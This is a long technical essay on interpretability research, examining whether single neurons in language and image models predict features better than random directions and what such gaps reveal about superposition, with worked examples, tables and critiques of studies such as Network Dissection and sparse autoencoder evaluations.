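A neuron may respond to a feature that is broader or narrower than the label. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. With precision and recall defined as before, its scores are as follows (they swap the two names, because they use the label to predict the neuron):

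| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

High recall with low precision thus suggests that the neuron's feature is broader than the label, and the reverse suggests that it is narrower. Gurnee and colleagues found an example of each in Pythia-6.9B. A neuron in layer 8 had high recall but low precision for passive verbs, because it responded to all of them but also to neighbouring prepositions and to participles that modify a noun, like "written" in "a letter written yesterday". A neuron in layer 9 had high precision but low recall for verbs. It responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive ones, among other exceptions.

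As with the compound words, low precision may also come from unrelated responses or a low threshold. Finding the cause requires reading the neuron's false positives.

When a dataset is as narrow as the feature being tested, the feature's narrowness can go unnoticed. Kantamneni and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder output that detected "living room", one of the 21 compound words, with an AUC of 0.99 in English. Its AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the test passages into French, because it detects the English phrase rather than the concept.

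Labels that are too broad can make neurons look less special than they are. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting. If the label covers all words in capitals, each of the larger model's neurons would miss many of them. The best neuron would then score lower, and the gap between neurons and random projections would probably be smaller, even though every neuron was aligned with a feature. Anyone repeating the experiment on a newer, larger model should check whether the old labels still match what its neurons detect.

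### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a check for a different problem, that a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it wherever the word appears, so in part-of-speech tagging "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. Since the labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can only predict them by identifying the word and memorising its label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

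They tested this on ELMo, an older language model, with 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could have memorised most of the answers. The check is still useful on newer models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that probes identify a word's dictionary form with 80–100% accuracy in early layers, but with a selectivity close to zero.

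*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unrealistic because they give a word like "love" the same label whether it is a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task's random labels must come entirely from the probe.

Control tasks were designed to detect probes that memorise arbitrary labels. A single-neuron probe has only one weight and one threshold, so it can't memorise such labels for thousands of words. Its selectivity would therefore usually be high when its accuracy was high, even if it relied on a spurious cue. The autoencoder output that responded to full stops, for example, would fail on random labels and so look highly selective.

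Searching thousands of neurons gives some capacity to fit arbitrary labels, so the idea of a control task is useful here. All 2,000 positives for "social security" end in the same two words. In one sense, they are a single positive example, and testing on new passages doesn't change that. Suppose the negatives contain 500 different word pairs, and the pair each neuron responds to most strongly is random. About 16 of the 8,192 neurons would then respond more strongly to "social security" than to any of the 500, so a near-perfect score would be unsurprising even if the network had learned nothing specific to the phrase.

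Random directions get the same number of tries as neurons, so the gap between their scores is still informative, even though a neuron's score alone is not. But a gap might also appear for any frequent pair of words. A good control would be to repeat the whole test, with both neurons and random directions, on ordinary pairs of similar frequency, such as "old house". If the gaps were just as large, the result would apply to pairs of tokens in general, not specifically to compound words with a meaning of their own.

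Another control can test whether a probe relies on a specific cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. To check for this, the paper shuffles the real labels among states at the same position and trains a control probe on them. A probe that used only position would do as well with the shuffled labels, but all 50 main probes did better with the real ones, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

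The same shuffle would work for compound words, whatever the size of the probe. A researcher would group the passages by topic, shuffle the labels within each group, and repeat the search for the best neuron and the best random direction. Any score that remained in either basis would be due to topic and luck.

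## What a gap shows about superposition

Suppose that, after all these precautions, single neurons still predict a feature better than random directions do. One might draw any of three conclusions from this:

- Neurons are better than arbitrary directions for this feature.
- The feature is spread over several neurons.
- The layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is superposition.

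The gap is evidence only for the first conclusion. To learn whether a feature is spread over several neurons, a researcher has to compare *k*-sparse probes with different values of *k*. Superposition is a claim about the whole layer, so establishing it requires counting features.

### Four codes and what the probes would find

The simplified layer of 8,192 independent neurons makes this concrete. Suppose a dense probe with ideal weights has a separation of 4, and count any interference from other features as part of the noise. The table gives the balanced accuracy that each probe would reach under four codes. (The numbers are calculated for this layer, not measured in a model.)

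| Code | Best neuron | Best random direction | Best four neurons together | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated neuron | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sparse shared code | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Rotated basis, no superposition | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Dense code, with superposition | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.98 |

If a feature has a dedicated neuron, that neuron carries the whole feature, so giving the probe more neurons changes nothing. The gap between this neuron and the best random direction is then as large as it can be for a feature of this strength.

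In the sparse shared code, four neurons carry the feature equally, and each also responds to other features. Each neuron has a separation of 4/√4 = 2. The gap is still large, but a probe on all four neurons clearly outperforms the best single neuron.

In the rotated basis, the layer has at most 8,192 features, and their directions are perpendicular to each other but random relative to the neuron axes. The neurons are therefore another random basis, so the expected gap is zero. Even the best four neurons capture less than 1% of the squared separation, while a dense probe can undo the rotation and capture all of it.

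In the dense code, features outnumber neurons, and each feature again involves nearly every neuron with random weights. Any one feature looks exactly as it does in the rotated basis, so the two rows are identical.

The gap therefore separates the first two codes from the last two, and the four-neuron probe separates the first two from each other. No column tests for superposition. The dedicated-neuron row would look the same in the imaginary network whose neurons each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels, even though that network has twice as many features as neurons. The results for the sparse shared code could also occur without superposition. If we divided the layer into groups of four neurons and rotated each group so that four features shared its neurons equally, every feature would involve four neurons and every neuron would respond to four features, but there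 would be exactly as many features as neurons.

### The two-part argument

Gurnee and colleagues infer superposition from two premises, not from the gap alone. The first is that there are more features than neurons. The second is that the neuron basis is meaningful: aligning features with neurons benefits a model when it has enough neurons, and the model implements superposition with sparse combinations of neurons when it doesn't. If both premises hold and a model uses several neurons to represent a phrase, the likely reason is a shortage of neurons rather than an arbitrary rotation. The gap on compound words is their evidence for the second premise.

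That evidence does count against an arbitrary rotation of the whole layer, because neurons would do no better than random directions under such a rotation. But the second premise also concerns what the model would do if it had fewer features, which the experiment can't show. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, describes small networks that had enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Random initialisation still put several features on one neuron, and regularisation or noise could keep them there. So features can share neurons even when there is no shortage of neurons and the neuron basis is privileged. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model.

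Gurnee and colleagues support the first premise by pointing to the very long tail of phrases, facts and repeated patterns in internet text. Their main example is people. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons, and they think it probably stores facts about more people than that. A name usually consists of several tokens. They argue that the model can't store facts about all these people as sums of token embeddings, the vectors for the separate tokens, and that it needs a nonlinearity to detect the name as a whole.

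A model needs a nonlinearity to recognize athletes by their full names. Suppose it instead added a score for the first name to a score for the surname. The combined score of "Serena Williams" and "Lionel Messi" would then equal that of "Serena Messi" and "Lionel Williams", because both totals include the same four numbers. The model therefore couldn't put both real names above a threshold and both invented ones below it. "Social security" poses the same problem.

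The number of people GPT-3 has information about is weaker support for the premise. Nobody counted them, and the comparison is with all the neurons in the network, whereas superposition concerns a single layer. Considering a single layer makes the premise easier to satisfy, since a layer of Pythia-1B has only 8,192 neurons and English surely has more useful phrases than that. But that layer would have to represent more than 8,192 phrases, and Gurnee and colleagues tested only 21.

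A bigger difficulty is that a model can tell many people apart without having a feature for each. Fourteen neurons that are each on or off can form 16,384 patterns, which is twice the number of neurons in a Pythia-1B layer. A linear probe can pick out any one of these patterns by giving weight 1 to the neurons that are on in it and −1 to the others, because the sum is then highest for that pattern alone. If every pattern counted as a feature, fourteen neurons would contain more than 16,000 features. The premise is only interesting if a feature has to be more than a combination of other features.

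Evidence that the residual stream is crowded doesn't show that the neurons are. Pythia-1B has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of 2,048 coordinates, so the stream has to distinguish far more tokens than it has dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues call this representational superposition, because it only requires storing features and recovering them later. What they call computational superposition, which they consider less well understood, would require neurons to compute more features than there are neurons. According to the survey, the two also have very different theoretical limits. The number of sparse features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width, while the number it can compute for certain families of logical tasks grows at most roughly with the square of the width, if the depth and the precision of the weights are fixed.

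### The "social security" neurons

The best evidence that real models represent a phrase across several neurons comes from the three "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia-1B. All three mostly stay inactive when only one of the two words is present. Each also responds to many other inputs, but the sum of their activations distinguishes the phrase almost perfectly.

An example with invented numbers shows why adding the three neurons' activations helps. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 2 on "social security" and also fires on 2% of other word pairs, with activations of up to 4. A threshold on one neuron that accepts "social security" could then also accept up to 2% of other pairs. The three activations sum to 6 on "social security", so if the threshold on the sum is 6, a single neuron at 4 can't cause a false alarm. At least two have to fire together, and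 if their responses to other pairs are unrelated, this happens on only about 0.12% of those pairs. The method would fail if the three neurons tended to respond to the same other pairs, or if one of them sometimes reached 6 on its own.

Phrases of a fixed length suit this kind of code because only one can end at a given token. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features A and B. In alternating interference, B is present without A, and the model has to avoid mistaking it for A. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the model has to distinguish this from A at double strength. A threshold handles alternating interference well but not simultaneous interference. If two independent features are each present with probability *p*, alternating interference occurs with a probability roughly proportional to *p* and simultaneous interference with probability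 *p*². Simultaneous interference never occurs between two-token phrases, so they have no counterpart to the earlier example in which French and Python together looked like legal text at double strength.

Shi and colleagues describe a hand-designed network that works in a similar way. Each ReLU neuron is connected to a random subset of on-or-off inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are on. To check whether both inputs in a pair are on, one averages the neurons connected to both. Many neurons help detect each pair, and each of those neurons also helps detect many other pairs. This proves that a network can compute more features than it has neurons, but not that training finds such a solution.

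Do the "social security" neurons show that Pythia-1B has found one? They show polysemantic neurons and a phrase that is distributed over several of them. The groups of four rotated neurons have both properties without superposition. The difference lies in two numbers. Let each feature involve *s* neurons on average, and let each neuron respond to *r* features. Counting all the feature–neuron pairs in two ways gives

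number of features × *s* = 8,192 × *r*,

so features outnumber neurons exactly when *r* is larger than *s*. In the rotated groups, both are 4. If phrases typically involved three neurons and neurons typically responded to 30 unrelated features, the layer would have 81,920 features.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the compound-word neurons respond to a huge variety of phrases, which points in this direction, but they didn't estimate either average for a whole layer. The value of *s* is particularly uncertain. Usually one to five neurons stood out for a phrase, but the fiftieth-ranked neuron still scored well. If all 50 count as part of the code, features would outnumber neurons only if each neuron responded to more than 50 features on average.

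### Composition instead of superposition

The rival explanation is that the feature is composed of simpler features, each with its own neuron. Like a sparse shared code, this gives a poor probe score for one neuron and a good score for several. Gurnee and colleagues use athletes as an example. A layer might represent "athlete" with a single neuron, with several polysemantic neurons, or with one neuron each for footballers, baseball players, basketball players and so on. In the last case, "athlete" is a union of simpler features, since a person is an athlete if any of these neurons fires.

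One proposed way to tell a union from superposition is to check which neurons are active together. Under a union, each athlete activates only the neuron for their own sport, whereas under superposition, polysemantic neurons represent athletes jointly, so several activate for each athlete.

This check fails for a conjunction. A model could identify living female soccer players using one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer players. All three would be active for every person in the category, just as in a shared code. Suppose 20% of the people in a dataset play soccer, 25% are women and 70% are alive, independently of one another. The soccer neuron, which is the best single detector, would reach an F1 of only 0.30, while the three neurons together would be perfect. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons in Pythia-6.9B for gender and for whether a person is alive,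 so at least some of the ingredients exist. (The example assumes that all three neurons are in the same layer. A model can also build a feature up over several layers, a possibility that Gurnee and colleagues leave aside.)

The three "social security" neurons could form a conjunction but not a union, because they all respond to the phrase. For example, one neuron might respond to government programmes, another to phrases beginning with "social" and a third to abstract nouns, although nobody has proposed this particular reading.

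The best guide to whether a neuron is polysemantic is what else it responds to. A soccer neuron responds only to soccer, whereas a polysemantic neuron responds to inputs that have nothing in common. The compound-word neurons seem more likely to be polysemantic than to represent a conjunction of clean features, because it is hard to see what "prime factors" and "International Coven" share.

But this relies on human judgement about what is related. Gurnee and colleagues contrast polysemantic neurons with *faceted* ones, such as a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons because all are cutlery. They suggest clustering the texts that activate a neuron and checking whether the clusters share a meaning, but concede that nobody has formally defined shared meaning. For instance, "prime factors" and "International Covenant" are both fixed expressions, and a neuron might respond to both because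 of some property of fixed expressions that nobody has thought of.

The choice between the two explanations also affects the number of features. If every conjunction counted as a feature, the neuron for living people would be part of thousands of features, each involving only a few neurons. The formula above would then give far more features than neurons, even though every neuron had a single clear meaning.

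### The kink in the loss curve

Gurnee and colleagues saw a kink in the loss curves of the *k*-sparse probes, and its position might indicate how many neurons the model uses for a phrase. This makes sense for a simple code in which *m* neurons share a feature equally. The separation of the best *k* neurons grows as √*k* until *k* reaches *m*. The remaining neurons contribute nothing, so the curve has a kink at *m*.

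However, the curves for the random bases also have a kink. That kink can't indicate a number of neurons, because each coordinate of a random basis mixes all 8,192 of them. The simplified layer doesn't predict it either. In that layer, the best 100 random directions together capture about 10% of the squared separation, the best 1,000 about half, and the best 4,096 about 93%, so the loss should keep falling well into the thousands and level off gradually.

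Limited data may explain both kinks. Each additional weight must be estimated from the training passages, which, without regularisation, raises the expected held-out loss by roughly 1/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of passages. With 8,000 passages, a hundred uninformative coordinates would add about 0.006, which is negligible when the loss is 0.5 but not when it is 0.01. On this explanation, the curve stops falling when the estimation error from another coordinate raises the loss as much as its information lowers it. Repeating the experiment with twice as many passages would test this. If a kink moved to a larger *k*, it would at least partly reflect the amount of data.

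Even if a kink did reflect the code, it could give the wrong number of neurons. If two neurons always fire together in the dataset, a sparse probe needs only one of them and may leave out the other. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the neurons a probe has selected and searching again to find those it missed. The number also depends on the negative examples. Many single neurons could almost perfectly distinguish a phrase from word pairs that share one of its words, but separating "social security" from all other text took three neurons.

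The comparison between the bases is more informative than the kink. The lower loss in the neuron basis suggests that phrases are concentrated in fewer neurons than random directions, but it doesn't show how many neurons.

### Large weights and negative biases

Another argument for superposition uses the model's weights instead of its activations. For every neuron in all seven Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the bias by the length of the neuron's input weight vector. The product was very different in the early layers, where neurons with large input weights tended to have strongly negative biases. They take this as a sign that roughly the first quarter of the layers use much more superposition than the rest.

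Their reason comes from a construction that stores any number of features in two dimensions, provided only one is active at a time. Place *n* points at equal distances around a circle of radius α and let each point represent a feature. To read the features back, use one ReLU unit per feature. Its input weights are the coordinates of that feature's point, and all the units have the same bias *b*. When feature *i* is active, unit *j* computes

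ReLU(α² cos(2π(*i* − *j*)/*n*) + *b*).

The output should be 1 for the active feature and 0 for all others. The nearest neighbours on the circle are the hardest to silence, which leads to two conditions:

α²(1 − cos(2π/*n*)) = 1,  *b* = −α² cos(2π/*n*).

Neighbouring points are then always √2 apart, so the circle must be larger to fit more points. The bias has to cancel an overlap between neighbours that is nearly as large as α².

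| Features | Length of input weights (α) | Bias (*b*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| 10 | 2.29 | −4.24 | −9.7 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 | −11,400 |

(The formula that Gurnee and colleagues print for the product is actually the formula for the bias alone. Both fall as *n* rises, so their argument is unaffected.)

They acknowledge that the construction has one ReLU unit for every feature, so the crowding is in the two-dimensional vector that the units receive, which corresponds to the residual stream and not to the neurons. They expect the same mechanism to reduce interference when there are fewer neurons than features, but call the evidence suggestive and accept that something else could explain the weights.

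Two dimensions are also a misleadingly extreme case. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) analyse the same kind of readout in any number of dimensions *d*. In the best arrangement of unit vectors, the overlap between any two is only about 1/√*d* and hardly depends on the number of vectors. In a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, the smallest possible maximum overlap is 0.020 with 10,000 features and 0.022 with a million. With input weights of length 1 and overlaps this small, a bias of −0.5 would separate active from inactive features as long as no more than 22 were active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove in general that such arrangements work when the number of active features is at most of order √*d*. Superposition in a wide layer therefore still requires a negative bias, but the bias need not become enormous as features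 are added.

A negative bias is also useful without superposition. A neuron that should fire only when "social" and "security" are both present can compute ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1), where *x* and *y* are 1 if their word is present and 0 otherwise. Gurnee and colleagues give this formula in discussing what neurons might compute. If early layers mainly combine tokens into phrases, their neurons should have negative biases even if each responds to a single phrase. The pattern in the weights is therefore good evidence that early layers work differently from later ones, but weak evidence that the difference is superposition.

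### How the 2026 survey grades the evidence

Gurnee and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had provided the clearest evidence to date of superposition in full-scale language models. Shi and colleagues are more cautious in their survey. They sort claims about features into six levels, from a feature being statistically present in the activations to an account of the computation that correctly predicts the effects of new interventions. A successful probe supports only the two lowest levels, that a feature is present and that a given kind of decoder can read it. They treat superposition in the compound-word neurons as Gurnee and colleagues' interpretation, noting that the study did not try to show more features than neurons and that the neurons may instead be responding to a conjunction of finer features. This assessment seems fair, though the variety of the neurons' other responses is some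 evidence against the conjunction.

To measure superposition, Shi and colleagues define a *packing degree*, the largest number of features with overlapping directions that a single decoder can read to a fixed accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 means that the layer has more readable features than dimensions. The result depends on the decoder. In one of their examples, a single number *h* equals *f*₁ − *f*₂, where the two features are independent and each is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. A ReLU decoder reads *f*₁ as ReLU(*h*) and *f*₂ as ReLU(−*h*), and is wrong only when both features are present. With *p* = 0.05, it explains 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder explains 50%, however rare the features are. If the required accuracy is 90%, the ReLU decoder can therefore read two features from one dimension, while the linear decoder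 can read none.

According to the survey, whether a test could certify superposition from activations alone depends on the list of features, the required accuracy and the type of decoder. For one layer of Pythia-1B, the list would need more than 8,192 features, none of them just a combination of others. Sparse autoencoders can't supply this count by themselves, because researchers choose the number of outputs before training. They chose 16 million for one trained on GPT-4's activations.

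Even a successful count would need a control. The survey reports that suitable random one-layer networks make every pairwise combination of their input features readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√*m* for *m* neurons. A researcher who read 10,000 two-word phrases from a layer of Pythia-1B would have to repeat the count on an untrained copy, because some of those phrases might be readable there too.

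## Comparisons that use other measures

In the compound-word experiment, single neurons predicted a phrase better than random directions did. A 2013 study compared the two using a method other than probing and found no advantage for neurons. Later results conflict with that finding and sometimes with each other. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies scored directions and which layers they took them from.

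### Looking at the strongest activations

The simplest measure is to sort a large set of inputs by their value along a direction and see whether the top inputs have anything in common. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did this for single neurons and random directions, using held-out images. They tested a classifier of handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs. In the digit network, the top images for one neuron shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The top photographs also seemed to form meaningful groups, both for neurons and for random directions. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neuron basis is no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer.

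They judged the images by eye, without independent raters or counts, and didn't check how often a random handful of images would seem to have something in common.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, added these controls in a language model. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each sentence, they kept one vector of 768 coordinates from the final layer. For each of 25 coordinates and 33 random directions, they took the ten sentences with the highest values. They also took 29 random sets of ten sentences. Two annotators searched each set for a pattern without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

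| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Sentences fitting the pattern, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values on one coordinate | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Highest values along a random direction | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| At random | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Annotators' eagerness to find patterns therefore doesn't fully explain them, but random directions have them about as often as coordinates do. The samples are small, and the margin of error on the difference between 80% and 82% is about 20 percentage points, so the coordinates could still be moderately better. These coordinates are part of BERT's residual stream and aren't neurons in the strict sense, and the architecture gives little reason to expect them to do better than random directions.

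Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly found that a direction's apparent meaning changes with the dataset. On Quora, the top sentences for coordinate 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, they described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Coordinates had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

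They attribute this to two properties of BERT's vectors and to some annotator error. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction form a related cluster. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the cluster at the far end of the same direction differs from one collection to another.

Some coordinates did have a meaning that held across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often particular words occurred at different points along each coordinate. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily along the coordinate for 23–30% of coordinate-word pairs. When they compared the novels with one of the Wikipedia sets, the frequency rose in both for 3.0% of pairs and fell in both for 2.9%. If the two collections were unrelated, each figure would be about 1.5%. Shared meanings are therefore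 more common than chance would produce, but much rarer than the results from one collection would suggest.

Using varied text reduces the risk of the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies are less exposed to it because the top examples for each come from at least two parts of the Pile. The paper acknowledges that a neuron whose strongest activations all occur in one kind of text could still be misleading.

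A short list of top examples favors random directions even when the text is varied. Suppose there are 100,000 images, 500 on each of 200 topics. Suppose also that, along a random direction, the topic averages have a standard deviation of 1, and images have a standard deviation of 0.5 around their topic's average. The topic with the highest average would typically supply about eight of the top ten images, but only about 43% of the top 500. For a neuron dedicated to that topic, all of the top 500 images would be on it. Both top-ten lists would appear to show a clear pattern, so distinguishing the neuron from the random direction requires a longer list.

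### Overlap with labelled image regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) retested the conclusion of Szegedy and colleagues with a measure that uses far more than the top few images. They assembled images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and their parts. Most labels mark the exact pixels a concept covers.

In a convolutional layer, each neuron has one activation for every position in the image. Bau and colleagues scored a neuron in four steps:

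1. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
2. Mark the region of each image where the neuron is above this threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the area covered by both the marked region and the concept by the area covered by at least one of them. This is the intersection over union, or IoU.
4. Take the concept with the highest IoU, and count the neuron as a detector for it if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

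Bau and colleagues counted the different concepts detected by the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They then multiplied the activations by a random orthogonal matrix and counted the concepts detected by the 256 new directions. The number of concepts fell by 80%. Smaller rotations produced smaller drops.

This comparison is fair in the most important sense, because both bases have the same number of directions and get the same search over concepts. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, and the count fell in both.

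The rotation did not destroy information. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it. Brown and colleagues' rotations did lasting damage, but those came before the nonlinearity.

The 80% drop should be read with care because the threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If the neuron's region and the concept cover equal areas, the neuron can pass even when 92% of its active area lies outside the concept. But a concept that covers more than about an eighth of the total area could hardly ever have a detector, because each neuron is active on only 0.5% of that area. Bau and colleagues report that their comparisons come out the same with other thresholds. The count also falls when several directions detect the same concept, so the drop doesn't show that 80% of the directions lost their meaning.

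The list of concepts is also incomplete. Among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted the automatic label for 71% in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first layer.

This layer is narrow, which makes it less surprising that a fifth of the concepts remained. By the earlier formula for independent neurons, the best of 256 random directions in 256 dimensions has about 19% of the separation of an ideal dense probe, compared with 4.4% in a layer of 8,192 neurons.

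Two of Zhou and colleagues' other results bear on why neurons align with concepts. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, significantly reduced the number of concepts detected. They suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns. Widening the layer from 256 to 768 neurons produced many more detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. This is consistent with the original layer having too few neurons for its features. But a wider layer also has more chances to match a concept, and they don't report results for a rotated version of the wide layer, which would show how much this matters.

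### How both image studies can be right

Szegedy and colleagues found no difference between neurons and random directions, while Bau and colleagues found a large one in a network of the same design. The length of the list of top images probably explains part of this discrepancy. Zhou and colleagues show a random mixture that looks like a consistent head detector from its top images, although its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best neuron. In the example with 200 topics, the top ten images for the random direction and the dedicated neuron also look much alike, but if we treat the top 500 images as the marked region, the random direction has an IoU of about 0.27 and the neuron has an IoU of 1.

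The layer may matter too. Szegedy and colleagues discuss the last feature layer, which in AlexNet is fully connected and comes after the convolutional layers. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that neurons in such layers seem to respond to an amalgam of different images. An image generated to activate one of them strongly looked like a yellow dog combined with a bathtub. If the neurons already mix unrelated things, random combinations of them will not look much less coherent than the neurons do.

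So the 2013 result is good evidence that a coherent set of top images is a poor test of whether neurons are special, but only weak evidence that they aren't. Scoring both kinds of layer with both measures would show how much of the conflict each explanation accounts for.

### Explanations written by language models

Network Dissection can only find concepts that somebody has labelled. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) avoids this limit by having a language model write the description. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise the method in *Automated Interpretability*, GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of what activates it. A second copy then uses only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted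 and actual activations.

Scoring explanations by correlation penalises polysemantic neurons. If a neuron responds to *r* independent features that contribute equally to its variance, an explanation that perfectly describes one of them can have a correlation of at most 1/√*r*. With four features, the limit is 0.5.

The neurons of GPT-2 XL scored poorly. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average in layer 10 was 0.147, even though half the test passages strongly activated the neuron. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions easier to explain. They started from random directions, had GPT-4 explain each one, adjusted the direction to fit the predictions better, and repeated these steps. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, better than about 98.5% of the neurons.

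The search that produced the 0.718 score started from random directions but optimised them for the same score that the comparison uses, so the result doesn't measure how well random directions would do. It shows that some directions are far more explainable than the typical neuron, but not that the network uses them.

A high score also doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons respond to all texts about the concept in their explanation and to no others. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates. A correlation can be high despite such errors if the explanation correctly predicts a few very strong activations.

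Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did include ordinary random directions. They worked mainly with the residual stream of Pythia-70M, and compared five kinds of direction:

- the coordinates of the stream
- random directions
- principal components, the directions with the most variance
- independent components, which are as far from Gaussian as possible
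- directions learned by a sparse autoencoder.

They scored 150 directions of each kind. For each direction, GPT-4 wrote an explanation from five passages that strongly activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict the activations in five other strongly activating passages and five random ones. Each passage had 64 tokens, so each score is based on only 640 tokens.

The learned directions were the most interpretable by a wide margin in the early layers. Their lead shrank with depth, and they were about level with the independent components in layer 4 and barely ahead in the last layer. These averages are given only as charts. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random passages, the scores were lower, but the learned directions still came first.

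The coordinates of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions. This agrees with the BERT result, and neither contradicts an advantage for MLP neurons. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* found an advantage for residual coordinates, but it measured their correlation with known linguistic features, which may be a more sensitive measure than a generated explanation.

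When Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders on MLP activations, they again found many directions that were more interpretable than the neurons. The method worked less well there. Many learned directions never became active, and in some dictionaries with twice as many directions as neurons, fewer than half of the directions were active enough to score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions of them with random weights. In many settings, the automated interpretability scores were similar for the trained and random models. A plausible reason is that a random network still preserves a lot of information about its input, such as the current token, which a learned direction can pick out. Comparisons between directions within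 one network remain meaningful because all the directions have access to the same information, but a high score on its own is not evidence that the network learned the feature in training.

### Why neurons can beat random directions and lose to learned ones

It may seem odd that neurons do better than random directions if learned directions do better still. The sparse shared code from the previous section shows how this happens. Four of 8,192 independent neurons carry a feature equally, and a dense probe has a separation of 4. A direction's separation is then 4 times the cosine of its angle to the feature:

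| Direction | Angle to the feature | Separation | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8,192 random directions | 87.5° | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Best neuron | 60° | 2 | 0.84 |
| Learned direction that finds the feature | 0° | 4 | 0.98 |

The neurons are a fixed set of candidates, and in this code some of them happen to lie fairly close to the feature. A learning procedure can choose any weights, so it can find the combination of four neurons that a random search would almost never find. If each feature had its own neuron, the learned directions would be the same as the neurons and have no advantage over them.

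That learned directions do better than neurons is therefore evidence of distributed representations, but not of superposition. Cunningham and colleagues' own results support this distinction. Autoencoders with fewer directions than the residual stream has coordinates found similarly interpretable directions, though they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Part of the sparse autoencoder's lead over random directions may come from its training objective, which favours directions that are rarely active. The autoencoder can also give each direction its own threshold, whereas the random directions in this comparison had a fixed threshold of zero. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in one check, the thresholds did not explain the result.

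People also find learned directions easier to interpret. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 participants for three experiments on the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a direction and nine that didn't, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group, so guessing would be right half the time. The directions were 80 neurons per network and a learned counterpart for each. To find each counterpart, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that most activated the neuron and broke down the layer's activations on them into ten directions with no negative weights. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

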